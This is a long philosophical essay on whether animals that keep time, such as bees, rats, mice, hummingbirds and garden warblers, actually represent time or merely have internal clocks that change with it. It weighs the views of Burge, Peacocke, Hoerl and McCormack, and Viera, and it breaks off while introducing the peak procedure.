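# Can a system keep time without representing time?

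## Representing time and merely changing with time

Temporal representation is the capacity of a person, an animal or a machine to have internal states about time, for example that five days have passed, that the bell rang before the door opened, or that it is nearly noon. Psychologists and philosophers use it to explain why so much behaviour is well timed. Hamsters go to a feeding place at the hour when food appears there, and hummingbirds return to a flower at about the time its nectar has refilled. Alternatively, the animals might keep time well without having any states about time, because they have states only about food and flowers, which appear, fade or change on a schedule that happens to suit the world.

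Two jars of stew show the difference between representing time and merely changing with it. One is labelled "Cooked on 3 June, keeps five days". The other is labelled "Good to eat", in ink that takes five days to fade completely. Nobody in the house eats from a jar whose five days are up or whose label is blank. Both labels stop people from eating the stew after five days, but only the dated one represents time.

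The two labels can be wrong about different things. If the cook loses track of the days and writes 5 June, the dated label is wrong about when the stew was cooked. If the ink on the fading label comes from a bad batch and lasts nine days instead of five, the label still reads "Good to eat" on the seventh day. It is then wrong about the stew, but it can't be wrong about how many days have passed, because nothing on it refers to a number of days.

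Dates also let people work out which of two jars is older, and throw the stew out early if they learn that the recipe keeps for only three days. Fading labels that are still legible help with neither task. But a date is useless to anyone who doesn't know today's date, while a fading label works at a glance, so the ink may be the better design for a household that only needs to avoid old stew.

Now suppose that the ink fades evenly and somebody tapes a colour chart to the refrigerator door, with one shade for each day. People match the label against the chart to find the age of the stew. The chemistry is the same, but the ink is now a clock. Kaufmann and Viera (2026), in *Temporal Cognition in Apes*, make this point with water. A leaking tap fills a bucket about once a day, and a householder whose basil needs water every 24 hours follows the rule "when the bucket is full, water the plant".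 Someone else with the same kind of bucket and drip uses the water level to measure time, and follows the rule "when 24 hours have passed, water the plant". The two arrangements are physically identical, so Kaufmann and Viera look for the difference in how the process is used. They grant that a bucket may be a clock only because of people who can already think about time. An animal's brain has no such person inside it, so whatever makes a process there a clock has to come from the rest of the brain.

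### Content and functional role

A representation is an internal state that is about the world and can be accurate or inaccurate. Its content is how it represents the world to be, and we can specify this by its accuracy conditions, which are how the world has to be for the state to be accurate. *A Succession of Feelings, in and of Itself*, by the philosopher Christoph Hoerl (2013), describes a view of perception along these lines, on which an experience is accurate to the extent that the things experienced exist and are as the experience represents them. A state has temporal content if its accuracy conditions include something about time.

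A state's functional role is separate from its content and covers what causes the state, what the state causes, and how long it lasts. A belief that there is a bone under the tree might last a minute in one dog and a month in another. The content is the same in both dogs, since the belief's truth does not depend on how long it lasts. Decay rates, cycles and update schedules belong to the functional role as long as the system does not read them or reason with them.

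In *Temporal updating, temporal reasoning, and the domain of time*, Hoerl and McCormack (2019) compare two possible explanations of why a dog that has buried a bone later comes back to dig in the same spot. In the first, burying the bone gave the dog the belief "there is a bone here", and that belief persisted. In the second, the dog believes that it buried a bone here in the past. Hoerl and McCormack point out that this belief would not be enough to start the dog digging, because the dog would also need a general belief such as "buried bones stay put". Both explanations account for the dog digging in the right place, but the first depends on how long a belief lasts, while the second depends on the dog having a belief about the past.

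### The time a state takes and the time it is about

William James, the American psychologist, wrote in 1890 that "a succession of feelings, in and of itself, is not a feeling of succession". Johann Friedrich Herbart had made nearly the same remark in 1834, and Edmund Husserl and Wilfrid Sellars later made versions of their own. Hoerl finds three different arguments behind the remark, and philosophers have used some of them to take sides in a dispute about how we hear a melody. Intentionalists hold that when a listener hears *re* after *do*, the experience at that moment is directed at both the *re* and the *do* that has just sounded. Extensionalists hold that the listener hears one note after the other because the experience itself stretches over the interval. Hoerl argues that none of the three arguments defeats the extensionalists.

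Whichever side is right, states that follow one another in time are not about time merely because they do so. This weaker claim depends on the words "in and of itself". The thought that the Hundred Years' War lasted more than a century takes a second or two. A hungry animal may be in the state "food here" for an hour without that state having to represent an hour.

An old experiment with fighting fish illustrates the same distinction in perception. In 1932 Gerhard Brecher showed the fish a picture of another fish in brief repeated flashes. They attacked when the flashes came at about 30 per second, but not at slower rates, so their visual system must have gathered information across several flashes. Hoerl and McCormack deny that this gives the fish any representation of a succession. On their view, the process produces the state "another fish is here". The experiment does not prove them right,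 since the fish would attack on either reading. It does show that a process can need time and still produce a state with no time in its content.

### What a state about time can be about

Temporal content comes in several kinds, and a system might have one without the others.

| Kind of content | Example | Inaccurate if |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The bell rang before the food came | The food came first |
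| Duration | The light has been on for twenty seconds | It has been on for forty |
| Phase of a cycle | It is late afternoon | It is morning |
| Particular date | The stew was ready on 3 June | It was ready on 5 June |
| Past or future | The storm is over | The storm is still to come |

Phase, a position in a repeating cycle, is easy to confuse with date, which occurs only once. The philosopher John Campbell, whose view Hoerl and McCormack discuss, accepts that an animal with a daily internal clock may represent something as happening at noon, but adds that the animal has no use for the difference between noon today and noon yesterday.

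A different division comes from Latham, Miller and Pedersen, in *Mental time travel in animals* (2024). They ask in what ways a creature could represent when something happened, and they find four:

- Relative distance is how long ago an event took place, or how long it will be until it does.
- What they call temporal relativities are an event's relations to other events, such as before, after or between.
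- A timeline, or temporal map, gives several events their places as earlier and later.
- A creature may also represent an event simply as past or as future.

They argue largely from examples in which one of these occurs alone. Someone may remember that the quarrel with Felicity came after the new bed arrived and before the wedding, but have no idea how long ago any of it was. Someone else may know that the bed came on 20 May, the quarrel on 22 May and the wedding on 25 May, but not know today's date, and so not know how far these events are from the present. A patient may feel relief that a painful dental procedure is over without placing it at any particular time.

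To illustrate relative distance, Latham and colleagues cite experiments by William Roberts and colleagues in which rats succeeded with cues about how long ago something happened but failed with cues about its location in time. Latham and colleagues think that representing when something happened typically means representing the event again, with a marker for its time. Roberts and colleagues credited the rats only with accumulators and fading memory traces, which do not represent the event again. The rats therefore illustrate relative distance in the sense Latham and colleagues intend only if they do more than Roberts and colleagues supposed, although Latham and colleagues allow a less demanding reading in some cases.

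Their list also omits phase, the kind of content that matters most for an animal with a daily clock. The list is mainly useful for preventing disputes about words. Psychologists use "mental time travel" to mean re-living one's past and imagining one's future, which requires some grasp of when things happen. On a liberal view, any one of the four kinds on the list supplies that grasp, while a strict view requires all four together. Two researchers could agree on every fact about a bird and still disagree about whether it travels mentally in time, because they apply different standards.

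### What is in dispute

A system that does the right thing at the right time may contain a state whose accuracy depends on an order, a duration, a phase, a date, or whether something is past or future, and that state may help produce the timing. Alternatively, the timing may come entirely from when the system's other states begin, change and end.

Both sides accept that the system is sensitive to time, meaning that its states or behaviour reliably depend on time. They also accept that it contains a timing process, which is an internal process that changes regularly as time passes, such as an oscillator, an accumulator or a fading trace. As Kaufmann and Viera observe, every model on which an animal represents time needs such a process too, so finding a clock in the brain doesn't settle whether the animal represents time. A deflationary explanation appeals only to the timing process and attributes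 no temporal content. Kaufmann and Viera think such an explanation is always available for any single piece of well-timed behaviour.

### Fixed, tuned and read out

How the rest of the system uses the timing process matters more. Let *x* be the current state of the process, for example how far the ink has faded, and let *θ* be the threshold at which behaviour changes.

In the simplest arrangement, *θ* is fixed, and so is the speed at which *x* moves. The fading ink is an example, as is an internal oscillator that releases sleep hormones once a day and has no connection to anything the animal perceives or remembers.

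Experience can also adjust the threshold. Different kinds of flowers refill with nectar at different speeds, and hummingbirds learn to time their visits accordingly. Pan and Carruthers, in *No doing without time* (2019), argue that this learning requires representations of time. They imagine a bird that drains a flower, returns after 20 ticks of its internal clock to find it full, drains it again, and returns after 10 ticks to find it almost empty. If the clock produces representations of time, the bird can store the fact that the flower takes between 10 and 20 ticks to refill. If it does not, Pan and Carruthers cannot see how the bird would learn when to return.

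Hoerl and McCormack reply that some states of the timer become associated with "this flower is full" and others with "this flower is empty". Every account must also explain how the timer comes to match the flower, since even a bird that stores a number of ticks must learn that number by visiting at different intervals. The reply seems right as far as it goes. A bird could raise *θ* for a type of flower after finding one empty and lower it after finding one full. The threshold would settle near the refill time without the bird ever storing a fact about how long flowers take to refill. So tuning alone does not establish temporal content.

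With a threshold, fixed or tuned, the only information available to the rest of the system is whether *x* has passed *θ*. With readout, the value of *x* itself is available, and other parts of the system can compare or combine it with other quantities. If *n* is the number of food items found and *x* the time spent looking, the system can compute the rate *n*/*x*. Pan and Carruthers point to foraging research which assumes that animals do something like this when deciding whether to leave a patch of food, comparing the rate of reward there with the average rate elsewhere and taking account of the travel time between patches. Pan and Carruthers do not see how a clock could contribute to a rate unless it produced something that the animal could combine with a quantity of food.

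Hoerl and McCormack answer with the example of a car's speedometer. The needle represents a rate, and a driver who sees it above the limit can brake without thinking about any other moment. The example supports a stronger point than theirs, because an old mechanical speedometer never divides a distance by a time. A spinning magnet drags the needle against a spring, and the faster the magnet spins, the further the needle moves. An animal could track its rate of feeding in a similar way. Suppose each item of food adds a fixed amount to a trace that is always fading. The trace will settle at a level proportional to the rate of feeding, even though no part of the animal has measured a duration. Good judgement about rates is therefore weaker evidence of readout than it seems.

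Better evidence would be a single timing process that serves many purposes. According to Kaufmann and Viera, someone who uses the bucket as a clock can treat half a bucket as half the time, even though watering the basil doesn't require this. The same person can time other jobs with it, or combine the reading with a speed to calculate a distance. The rule "when the bucket is full, water the plant" supports none of these uses. Kaufmann and Viera admit that a deflationary theorist could add assumptions one at a time until the simpler system did all of this too. They think the system would then have every mark of a clock, and the disagreement would be verbal.

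### The main answers

Hoerl and McCormack (2018), in *Thinking in and about time*, hold that animals and very young children manage with a model of only the present, which they overwrite as things change. Brown (2023), in *Inter-temporal rationality without temporal representation*, uses reinforcement learning, in which algorithms learn from reward, to argue that an agent could even choose rationally between sooner and later rewards without representing time. Pan and Carruthers think that animals already need states about time to learn what they do about intervals and rates. Kaufmann and Viera attribute such states to animals that use their timing processes in the varied ways people use clocks, and they believe that chimpanzees do. According to the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, a creature that represents time must be able to relate an earlier state of the world to a later one and appreciate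 the interval between them. The philosopher Tyler Burge requires much less, holding that sensitivity to time is enough if it works together with the animal's representations of other things, such as food.

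## Animals that expect food at a set time of day

Many animals learn that food appears in a certain place at a certain hour, and go there at that hour on later days. Biologists call this time-place learning. *Circadian clocks and memory* (Mulder, Gerkema and Van der Zee, 2013) lists bees, ants, fish, birds, rats and mice as examples. On Burge's view such an animal represents time, while Peacocke thinks a clock and a learned association explain the behaviour without any states about time.

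### Bees, rats and mice

Early in the twentieth century, a psychiatrist who ate breakfast in his garden noticed that bees came for his jam every day and still came when there was no jam. Popular Science's *Temperature tells honey bees what time it is* treats this as the first recorded hint that bees can tell the time. Ingeborg Beling published the first study of their memory for time in 1929. Later researchers trained bees to collect food at any hour of the day, at several different hours, and in different places at different hours.

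In 1955 Max Renner, an associate of the bee researcher Karl von Frisch, tested whether bees that feed at a fixed hour rely on local cues such as the sun or the temperature. He trained a hive in Paris to feed at 20:15. According to the magazine Ocean Navigator, the researchers then flew the hive to New York and set it up in an identical room. The bees came out at 20:15 Paris time, which was mid-afternoon in New York. If they had relied on a local cue, they should have come out at 20:15 New York time. TIME's *The Constant Bee* reported Renner's view that bees have a built-in sense of time that does not depend on the environment.

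A bee that measured 24 hours from its last meal would also have kept to Paris time, so the flight did not rule out that explanation. According to Mulder and colleagues, nobody had ruled it out for bees by 2013, or shown time-place learning in a bee kept alone.

Kaufmann and Viera introduce the philosophical dispute with a hamster that finds food in one branch of a maze in the morning and in another in the evening, without any outside cue to the time of day. They cite Mulder and colleagues, who used mice, but the experiment closest to their description used rats. *Discrimination of circadian phase in intact and suprachiasmatic nuclei-ablated rats* (Mistlberger and colleagues, 1996) describes six hungry rats in a T-shaped maze with a lever in each arm. The left lever produced food in a morning session and the right lever in an afternoon session seven hours later. All six rats learned this and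 chose better than chance in 85 to 95 per cent of sessions.

Van der Zee and colleagues gave mice a harder task. They kept the mice at 85 per cent of their normal weight and placed food in all three arms of a maze, behind metal grids that could give a mild shock. The left grid might be live at 9:00, the middle one at 12:00 and the right one at 15:00. A session counted as correct if the mouse visited both safe arms before the dangerous one, or never tried the dangerous one. A mouse that visited the arms in random order would leave the dangerous one until last in 33 per cent of sessions by chance. Within five days the mice averaged about 80 per cent correct.

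An animal can do well in such a maze without a daily clock. It may respond to a cue that differs between sessions, just as pelicans come to the dock at the same time each day because they hear fishing boats arriving. It may have learned an order, such as left arm first and right arm second. Or it may measure an interval from some event, like the lights coming on. Researchers test for a learned order by skipping the day's first session, since an animal that relies on order will then go to the first place at the second hour. They test for interval timing by keeping the light constant, which removes the lights-on event. The mice passed both tests. The rats chose correctly even after the experimenters swapped day and night or skipped one to three sessions.

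Other animals failed such tests. Several experiments found that Long Evans rats relied on the order of sessions. Mice aged 80 weeks avoided the shocks as well as mice aged 45 weeks, but skipped sessions disrupted them much more, so the older mice seem to have relied mainly on order. Falk compared two related weaver birds and found that the seed-eating species learned faster than the insect-eating one. Skipping a session disrupted the seed-eaters but not the insect-eaters, and Falk suggested that the seed-eaters learned faster because they learned less.

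The best evidence for a daily clock comes from birds. Biebach gave garden warblers a cage with four feeding rooms, each of which held food for three hours of a twelve-hour day. A bird that entered any room had to stay there for five minutes, so wrong choices wasted time. Within ten days the warblers chose the correct room about 75 per cent of the time, and they kept to the pattern even when all four rooms held food. Wenger and colleagues trained starlings in a similar cage and then left the lights on permanently. For almost a week the starlings kept moving from room to room on a daily rhythm, without daily changes in light to guide them.

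### A clock that light sets

A circadian clock is an oscillator inside the body that completes a cycle in about 24 hours. In mammals the main one is in the suprachiasmatic nucleus, a small region of the hypothalamus. Viera (2018), in *The Sense of Time*, describes how it works inside each cell. Two proteins, BMAL1 and CLOCK, join and switch on the genes *Per* and *Cry*, which produce the proteins PER and CRY. As PER and CRY build up, they join and stop BMAL1 and CLOCK from switching on the genes. The cell slowly breaks PER and CRY down, BMAL1 and CLOCK become active again, and the cycle restarts. Single cells keep rather erratic time, but the connections between them keep the whole region in a steady rhythm.

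The cycle needs no outside signal. The brain generates the rhythm, and light adjusts it to the 24-hour day (Aronin, Sagar and colleagues, 1990, *Light regulates expression of a Fos-related protein in rat suprachiasmatic nuclei*). The adjustment depends on cells in the retina that measure the general level of light and do not contribute to vision. Without light, the clock keeps its own period, which *Altered Phase-Relationship between Peripheral Oscillators and Environmental Time* reports as 23.77 hours for normal mice in constant darkness. These mice become active about 14 minutes earlier each day, or more than two hours earlier after ten days. Mice without the gene *Cry1* have a period of 22.59 hours, and mice without *Cry2* have a period of 24.19 hours.

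Surgery has shown how much an animal's daily rhythm depends on this clock. Ralph and colleagues bred one group of hamsters with a normal period and another with a period of about 20 hours. When they destroyed the suprachiasmatic nucleus, the animals' sleep, activity and body temperature became erratic. Transplants of tissue from hamster fetuses restored many of the rhythms, and each hamster then had its donor's period.

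The clock that guides an animal to food may be separate from the one in the suprachiasmatic nucleus. Rats without this nucleus performed as well as intact rats in Mistlberger's maze. *The suprachiasmatic nucleus is not required for temporal gating of performance* reports that hamsters without one still preferred a place mainly at the time of day when they had learned the preference. Several researchers suspect that meals adjust a second oscillator, but they have not fully located it. Genetic experiments have given mixed results. Mice that lacked both *Cry* genes never rose above 33 per cent in the three-armed maze, although they learned other spatial tasks normally. Mice with mutations in both *Per* genes learned the maze as well as normal mice, even though they too lose their daily rhythm of activity without a cycle of light and dark.

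### Two readings of the same oscillator

On the richer reading, the state of the clock in the evening means that it is evening. The animal remembers that there is food on the left in the evening, finds that it is evening, and goes left. Mulder and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which the animal stores the time of each event as a "time stamp" and later checks its clock to see whether the present time matches the stored one.

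On the deflationary reading, the animal doesn't store a time. During training, its expectation of food on the left becomes linked to whatever state its oscillator is in. When the oscillator returns to that state, the link revives the expectation. The state need not represent the evening, just as a smell that reminds someone of a kitchen need not represent the kitchen.

Experiments on time stamps in hamsters fit both readings. Cain, Chou and Ralph (2004), in *Circadian modulation of performance on an aversion-based place learning task in hamsters*, trained golden hamsters at a fixed time of day to tell a safe place from one where they received shocks. The hamsters strongly avoided the dangerous place 24 and 48 hours after their last session, but not after 32 or 40 hours. If the memory had only faded, it would have been weaker at 48 hours than at 32. A 24-hour clock returns to its state during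 training after 24 and 48 hours, but is eight hours away from it after 32 and 40. Cain, McDonald and Ralph (2008), in *Time stamp in conditioned place avoidance can be set to different circadian phases*, trained hamsters either 4 or 13 hours after the start of the day and found that the stamp could be set to either time. Shrestha, Šuchmanová and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit time-place conditioning alters Per2 mRNA expression selectively in striatum*, found the same effect in mice, with training times eight hours apart.

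The hamsters did not need to remember when the shocks came, because the place was dangerous whenever they were trained there. The psychologist Randy Gallistel interprets such results as evidence that animals automatically store the time of any important event, along with what happened and where. But the hamsters could just as automatically have linked the shocks to a state of the clock, which would produce the same pattern of avoidance. The maze results show that the animals connected places with phases of the clock, which is more than falling into a daily rhythm of activity. They do not show that any part of the brain compares a stored time with the present one, so they do not favour Gallistel's view either.

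Viera points out that an animal can arrive at the wrong hour either because it misremembers when the food is there or because its clock is wrong. The deflationary reading can also distinguish these errors, since the link may have formed with the wrong state of the oscillator, or the oscillator may have shifted after the link formed. The readings differ over whether a shifted oscillator makes the animal misrepresent the time.

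### Burge's argument from perception

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Burge distinguishes representing something from merely registering it, and holds that a state has content only where explanation requires it. A salmon on its way home swings its head from side to side, samples the water, and turns towards the side with more of the scent of its home stream. Its internal states correlate with the direction of the breeding ground, but the sampling and turning explain its success, so there is no reason to credit it with a representation of that direction. By contrast, the best explanations of what psychologists call lightness constancy do involve states that represent surfaces accurately or inaccurately. This is the visual ability that makes newspaper ink look black both indoors and in sunlight, although the ink in sunlight reflects far more light than the white paper does indoors.

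He then argues that every creature capable of perception can also represent time. Gross, in *Perception and the Origins of Temporal Representation*, sets out the argument in six steps, which in plainer words are these:

1. A creature can perceive only if it can put its perceptions to use, and the perceptions guide that use.
2. The use cannot always happen at the same instant as the perception.
3. Memory must therefore connect past perceptions with present or future use.
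4. This connection requires sensitivity to the order of events in time.
5. Sensitivity to time that works systematically together with perception is enough for temporal representation.
6. So a creature that can perceive can also represent time.

"Use" is meant broadly here and includes blushing and the way a deer freezes in headlights. Burge needs the first step because he thinks what an animal does helps determine what its perceptions are about. If a frog's perceptions never had any effects, there would be no reason to say they were about flies rather than some contrived alternative.

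Gross fills in the fourth step on Burge's behalf. Suppose that one stimulus causes a perception, which leaves a memory, and that a second stimulus then causes another perception. The creature can have that memory together with the second perception only if the first stimulus came before the second, so the combined state corresponds to an order of events. As with James's succession of feelings, this correspondence is not yet a representation of the order. The fifth step has to supply the representation, and Burge supports that step with examples, including an animal that follows a moving object with its eyes and a bee that links a phase of its daily clock with a perception of sugar water and returns at the same time the next day.

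### Gross's two objections

Gross first denies that perception has to carry its content forward in time. Burge himself allows for very simple perceivers, such as a creature that wakes, sees a colour, opens its mouth if the colour is the right one, and goes back to sleep. Gross imagines one that perceives only lightness and begins to glow at the same instant. The glow scares off the predator that the lightness usually signals, so the creature uses its perception without needing to remember what it perceived.

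Burge could answer that guidance takes time, so the perception doesn't guide the glow. But then the first step loses its support, because the use of a perception helps to fix what it is about, and a delay makes no difference to that. Gross imagines biologists who discover two species with closely matching visual systems, one of which responds after about 100 milliseconds and the other instantly. If guidance must take time, only the first species would perceive anything, which is hard to believe.

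The other objection is that, even if there is a delay, temporal content doesn't explain anything. Suppose a creature sees red, and 100 milliseconds later opens a pore to absorb the nutrient that red signals. The nutrient stays for at least five seconds, and the creature needs only two to absorb all it can use. It has only one perception at a time. We could describe its perception as "red now" and its state during the delay as "red a moment ago", but "red" explains its success just as well, because the delay is short and the nutrient lasts. The delay is then part of the state's functional role, not its content. Burge accepts that functional role and content can differ, since he thinks that perceptions register what causes them without representing it as their cause.

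Together these cases seem to me to refute the claim that all perceivers must represent time, but they do little to weaken the claim that bees do. Kaufmann and Viera list Gross alongside Peacocke as a critic who thinks we can explain such animals without temporal content. But Gross finds it "compelling" that Burge's bee can represent time, and doubts only that simpler creatures resemble it.

Gross also gives two reasons for not attributing temporal content to the creature that sees red. Its delay is fixed and too short to matter, and it never has to choose between several stored states. Neither reason applies to the mice in the three-armed maze, which hold memories of three dangerous arms and should act on a different one depending on the hour. But that isn't a reason to attribute temporal content to the mice, because a link between each memory and a phase of the clock can also bring out the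 right memory at the right hour.

### Morgan's Canon

In the 1890s the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's Canon, that we should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental ability if a lower one is enough. Peacocke applies a version of this rule to mental content. *Temporal Representation* (Liu 2026) illustrates it with the amakihi, a Hawaiian bird that returns to flowers once they have refilled with nectar. Burge holds that the bird represents time because its sense of time works together with its perception of the flowers. Peacocke holds that its nervous system may simply issue a command to go back and feed after a fixed delay. He argues that to represent time, a creature must relate earlier and later states of the world across an interval. Neither the amakihi nor the animals in the maze meet this criterion.

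It is controversial whether simpler explanations of animal minds are more likely to be true, so Kaufmann and Viera treat the Canon as a constraint on theories of content. If we talk of representation because it helps to explain and predict behaviour, then a theory is mistaken if it requires representation where representation helps with neither. This objection applies to Burge in particular, because he denied content to the salmon for the same reason. He can reply that the bee's clock works together with a perception of sugar water, while the salmon's sampling doesn't work together with any representation. But that perception has its content without the clock. Burge still has to give an explanation that improves when we add "at this time of day" to it.

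The Canon can also be too strict. If Kaufmann and Viera are right that any single behaviour has a deflationary explanation, anyone who applied the Canon to one behaviour at a time would never find an animal that represents time, however clever the animal was. Kaufmann and Viera instead test for varied uses of a clock, and the maze shows only one use.

Liu tries to reconcile the two philosophers by treating Burge's condition as necessary and Peacocke's as sufficient. This doesn't settle whether an animal that meets only Burge's condition, as the mice do, represents time. Liu decides such cases by asking whether the animal follows the passage of time continuously, applies its timing to different tasks and combines it with other information. The amakihi does none of these, so Liu concludes that it does not represent time. But if what matters is how an animal uses its timing, the argument no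 longer depends on the proposed reconciliation.

### A sense of time

Viera argues the opposite, that all mammals have a sense of time as genuine as sight or smell. He takes a sensory system to be a separate route by which information enters an animal's mind, which need not contribute to conscious experience. Biologists concluded that sharks and rays have an electrical sense because their other senses could not explain how they found prey under the sand. Viera reasons similarly about time, since no other sense explains how a rat in constant conditions expects food at the right hour.

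Time seems odd to sense because it doesn't act on the body as light acts on the eye. Viera answers with the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of information. A state *r* carries the information that something is *F* if the probability that it is *F* is 1 given *r* and the normal background conditions, but below 1 given the background conditions alone. This doesn't require causal influence. For example, two televisions that receive the same broadcast carry information about each other's pictures, although neither affects the other. A clock can carry information about the time without even a shared signal, because if it starts the day in the right state and runs at a regular rate, its later states match the later parts of the day.

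According to Viera, the clock's state has content of the form "now is *T*", where *T* is a part of the day. An interval timer's state would have a different content, such as "the food came so long after the light". He prefers the first description for two reasons. Animals still expect food at the usual hour after a day without food, so they can't be timing from the previous meal. And the errors of interval timers grow with the length of the interval, but daily behaviour does not show the large errors that such a timer would make over many hours.

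A rat has no concept of five o'clock. Viera compares it to a driver on a featureless road with evenly spaced rest stops. The car has a light that turns blue, green, yellow and red once between each pair of stops, as long as the speed is right. The driver can divide the road into stretches by color, and these are real places where the car can be, even though they correspond to no landmarks. The body's clock likewise divides the day into parts of its own.

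So far, this account doesn't allow for error, because a state that fails to match the time carries no information about it. Viera therefore adds that the clock's biological function is to carry information about the time of day, and that the systems that depend on it respond as if background conditions were normal. When conditions aren't normal, the clock misrepresents the time.

A working clock also carries information about the position of the sun and about its own chemistry, so we need a reason to say that its content is the time of day. Viera argues that responding to the clock benefits an animal only because the clock's states match the time of day. He describes how wild chipmunks behaved after researchers removed their suprachiasmatic nucleus. They moved about in their dens when chipmunks normally sleep, and weasels caught more of them than of the intact chipmunks. The clock's content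 need not be "weasels about", even if staying quiet at that hour helps only because of the weasels. The same clock also serves sleep, feeding and body temperature, and most of these have nothing to do with weasels. These functions have the time of day in common, as Viera suggests in a footnote.

Plants are harder for this approach. In 1729 Jean-Jacques d'Ortous de Mairan observed that the leaves of a mimosa open and close on a daily cycle even when nothing outside the plant marks the time. The plant's clock carries information about the time of day, it presumably has the function of doing so, and the leaves' movements depend on it. Viera can exclude the mimosa because it has no mind to receive the information. But then information and function are not enough for representation, and we again have to ask what a mind must do with a clock's states before they represent the time, which Burge and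 Peacocke disagree about.

Viera's evidence also concerns the suprachiasmatic nucleus, but rats that have lost it can still choose the correct arm. His account may apply equally to the oscillator that meals adjust, though that oscillator's function could be to match the feeding schedule instead of the day.

The theories have different implications for two clocks, one that only releases sleep hormones and one that guides an animal through a maze.

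| View | What gives a state temporal content, or is evidence of it | Sleep-hormone clock | Maze clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viera | Information about time, plus the function of carrying it | Probably represents time | Represents time |
| Burge | Sensitivity to time that works together with other representations | Does not | Represents time |
| Peacocke | A grasp of the interval between earlier and later states of the world | Does not | Does not |
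| Kaufmann and Viera | Varied use of the process as a clock | No evidence | Not shown |

Viera's two works reach different verdicts, but they do not flatly contradict each other. The later one is about reasoning with time, and it offers a test for detecting temporal representation without claiming that everything with temporal content must pass. Someone can therefore believe that the clock in a mouse's brain represents the time of day and still doubt that the mouse's choices in a maze are evidence that it does.

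### Noon today and noon yesterday

Even on Viera's account, the clock represents very little. "It is 5 pm" can be true on both Wednesday and Thursday. If the statement identified the present moment with a particular thing called 5 pm, Wednesday's moment would be identical to Thursday's. So it must attribute a property that many moments can share. The clock's "now is *T*" works in the same way, so it cannot specify a date.

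The experiments support Campbell's point about noon today and noon yesterday, because they repeat the same schedule every day, with food on the left every evening. If the food moved to the right arm every second evening, the clock's phase would not be enough to find it, and the animal would also need some way to tell one evening from the next. It could still find the food by alternating between the arms, as some rats do, without placing either evening in the past.

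### Jet lag

Viera's account implies that the clock in Renner's bees misrepresents the time on their first afternoon in New York, as does any clock that nobody has reset after a long flight, whether it is a watch or an oscillator in the brain. On the deflationary reading, the bees' clock is out of sync with New York time but isn't wrong about anything, and the only false state in the bees is the one about food.

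The flight also raises the question of what the bees' clock should match. If Renner had put out sugar water in New York at 20:15 Paris time, the bees would have been on time for it. Their clock is wrong only if its function is to match local daylight. A theory based on biological function can support that standard, since matching daylight is presumably how such clocks helped the bees' ancestors. Without an appeal to function, it is harder to decide whether the clock should match local daylight or the feeding time.

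When Falk moved the lights forward by six hours, the feeding times of the insect-eating weaver birds also moved forward, but by less than six hours. We would expect the same of an oscillator that light gradually resets, so a gradual return to local time doesn't show that an animal has discovered a mistake. Two pendulum clocks on the same beam can also fall into step without either correcting a belief about the time.

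For feeding, calling an animal's clock "out of step" explains as much as calling it "in error". Both descriptions predict that the animal will arrive at the wrong hour, and that everything else that depends on the same clock will shift too. The idea of error explains more in navigation. Starlings and bees find their direction from the sun, which moves across the sky, so they have to allow for the time of day. The sun's bearing changes by about 15 degrees an hour on average, so a bird whose clock is six hours off will misjudge its direction by roughly 90 degrees. In an experiment described in Freie Universität Berlin's *Maps in Their Heads*, researchers anaesthetised bees for six hours to disturb their clocks, then studied how the bees found their way. They concluded that bees also rely on a remembered map of landmarks.

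Here the bird has to combine the clock's state with the sun's position, which comes closer to a readout than anything in the maze. It might still have learned a separate link for each hour, so that a given clock phase and sun position together indicate south. Against this, Mulder and colleagues cite Budzynski, Dyer and Bingman (2000), who found that homing pigeons that had experienced only part of the sun's daily arc could use the sun to orient at all times of day. Those pigeons can't have learned a link for every hour, but they may have inherited a rough table of the sun's movements. In that case, they wouldn't have had to work anything out for the hours they had never experienced.

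## Animals trained to wait for a fixed interval

A daily clock is little help with food that reappears a certain time after an animal last ate it, because that can happen at any hour. Nectar reappears this way, so a bird that returns too soon to a flower it has drained wastes the trip, and if it stays away too long a rival may drink the nectar first.

### Flowers that refill

The amakihi, the bird Burge and Peacocke disagree about, drinks from the curved, almost closed flowers of the mamane tree and can't see which are full. *Systematic Patterns of Foraging for Nectar by Amakihi (Loxops virens)* (Kamil, 1975) reports 74 hours of observations of banded pairs in their territories, including their visits to marked clusters of flowers. About a third of the residents' visits were to clusters that a bird had already visited during the session. For intruders, which couldn't know where the residents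 had been, the share was two thirds. Residents came back to a cluster after 106 minutes on average. When a different bird made the second visit, the average gap was 80 minutes.

The field data don't show whether the amakihi times anything. A bird that timed its visits would behave like this, but so would one that remembered where it had recently fed or worked its way round the tree in a regular order. There is also no obvious delay for the bird to learn, because Kamil found that a cluster produces about 1.6 microlitres of nectar an hour through the day, so a later visit yields more.

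Experimenters can set the delay by using artificial flowers. In *Timing in Free-Living Rufous Hummingbirds, Selasphorus rufus*, Henderson, Hurly and colleagues (2006) gave each of three wild males eight cardboard flowers that held sugar solution. They refilled four flowers 10 minutes after the bird emptied them, and the other four after 20 minutes. The birds fed every six to ten minutes, so they had many chances to skip a flower that hadn't been refilled. The median delay before they returned was 12 to 14 minutes for the 10-minute flowers and 20 or 21 minutes for the 20-minute flowers.

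These medians include repeated visits to flowers that were still empty. When Henderson and colleagues counted only the first return after each meal, the birds came back to the slow flowers before the 20 minutes were up, though later than to the fast ones. So the birds had learned that some flowers take longer to refill than others, but it is less certain that they had learned how long each type takes.

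Hummingbirds may get some of their timing from the route they follow. In *From a sequential pattern, temporal adjustments emerge in hummingbird traplining*, Tello-Ramos, Hurly and Healy offered eight hummingbirds three patches of flowers that refilled after 20 minutes. The birds fed about every ten minutes and tended to visit the patches in the same order. A bird that repeats a route returns to each patch at fairly regular intervals, even if it doesn't track time. But visiting one patch per meal in strict rotation would have brought the birds back to each patch after 30 minutes, and they returned after 17 on average. The gaps between visits to a patch also grew longer over the experiment, so the birds seem to have adjusted their timing as well as followed a route.

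Peacocke explains the amakihi's behavior as following a command to go back and feed after a fixed delay. To fit the hummingbirds, his explanation must allow the delay to be learned and to differ between flowers. The bird also empties its eight flowers at different moments, so a single stopwatch that restarts at every meal can't time all eight delays. Henderson and colleagues think the bird remembers when it visited each flower. But it might instead have eight memories of the form "this flower is empty", each of which fades after roughly the right time.

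### The peak procedure

Laboratory experiments remove the route and give the interval a clear beginning. On a fixed-interval schedule, a light or tone comes on, and the first lever press after a fixed time, such as 30 seconds, produces food. Earlier presses do nothing. Rats and pigeons learn to wait through the first part of the interval and then respond quickly until the food comes.

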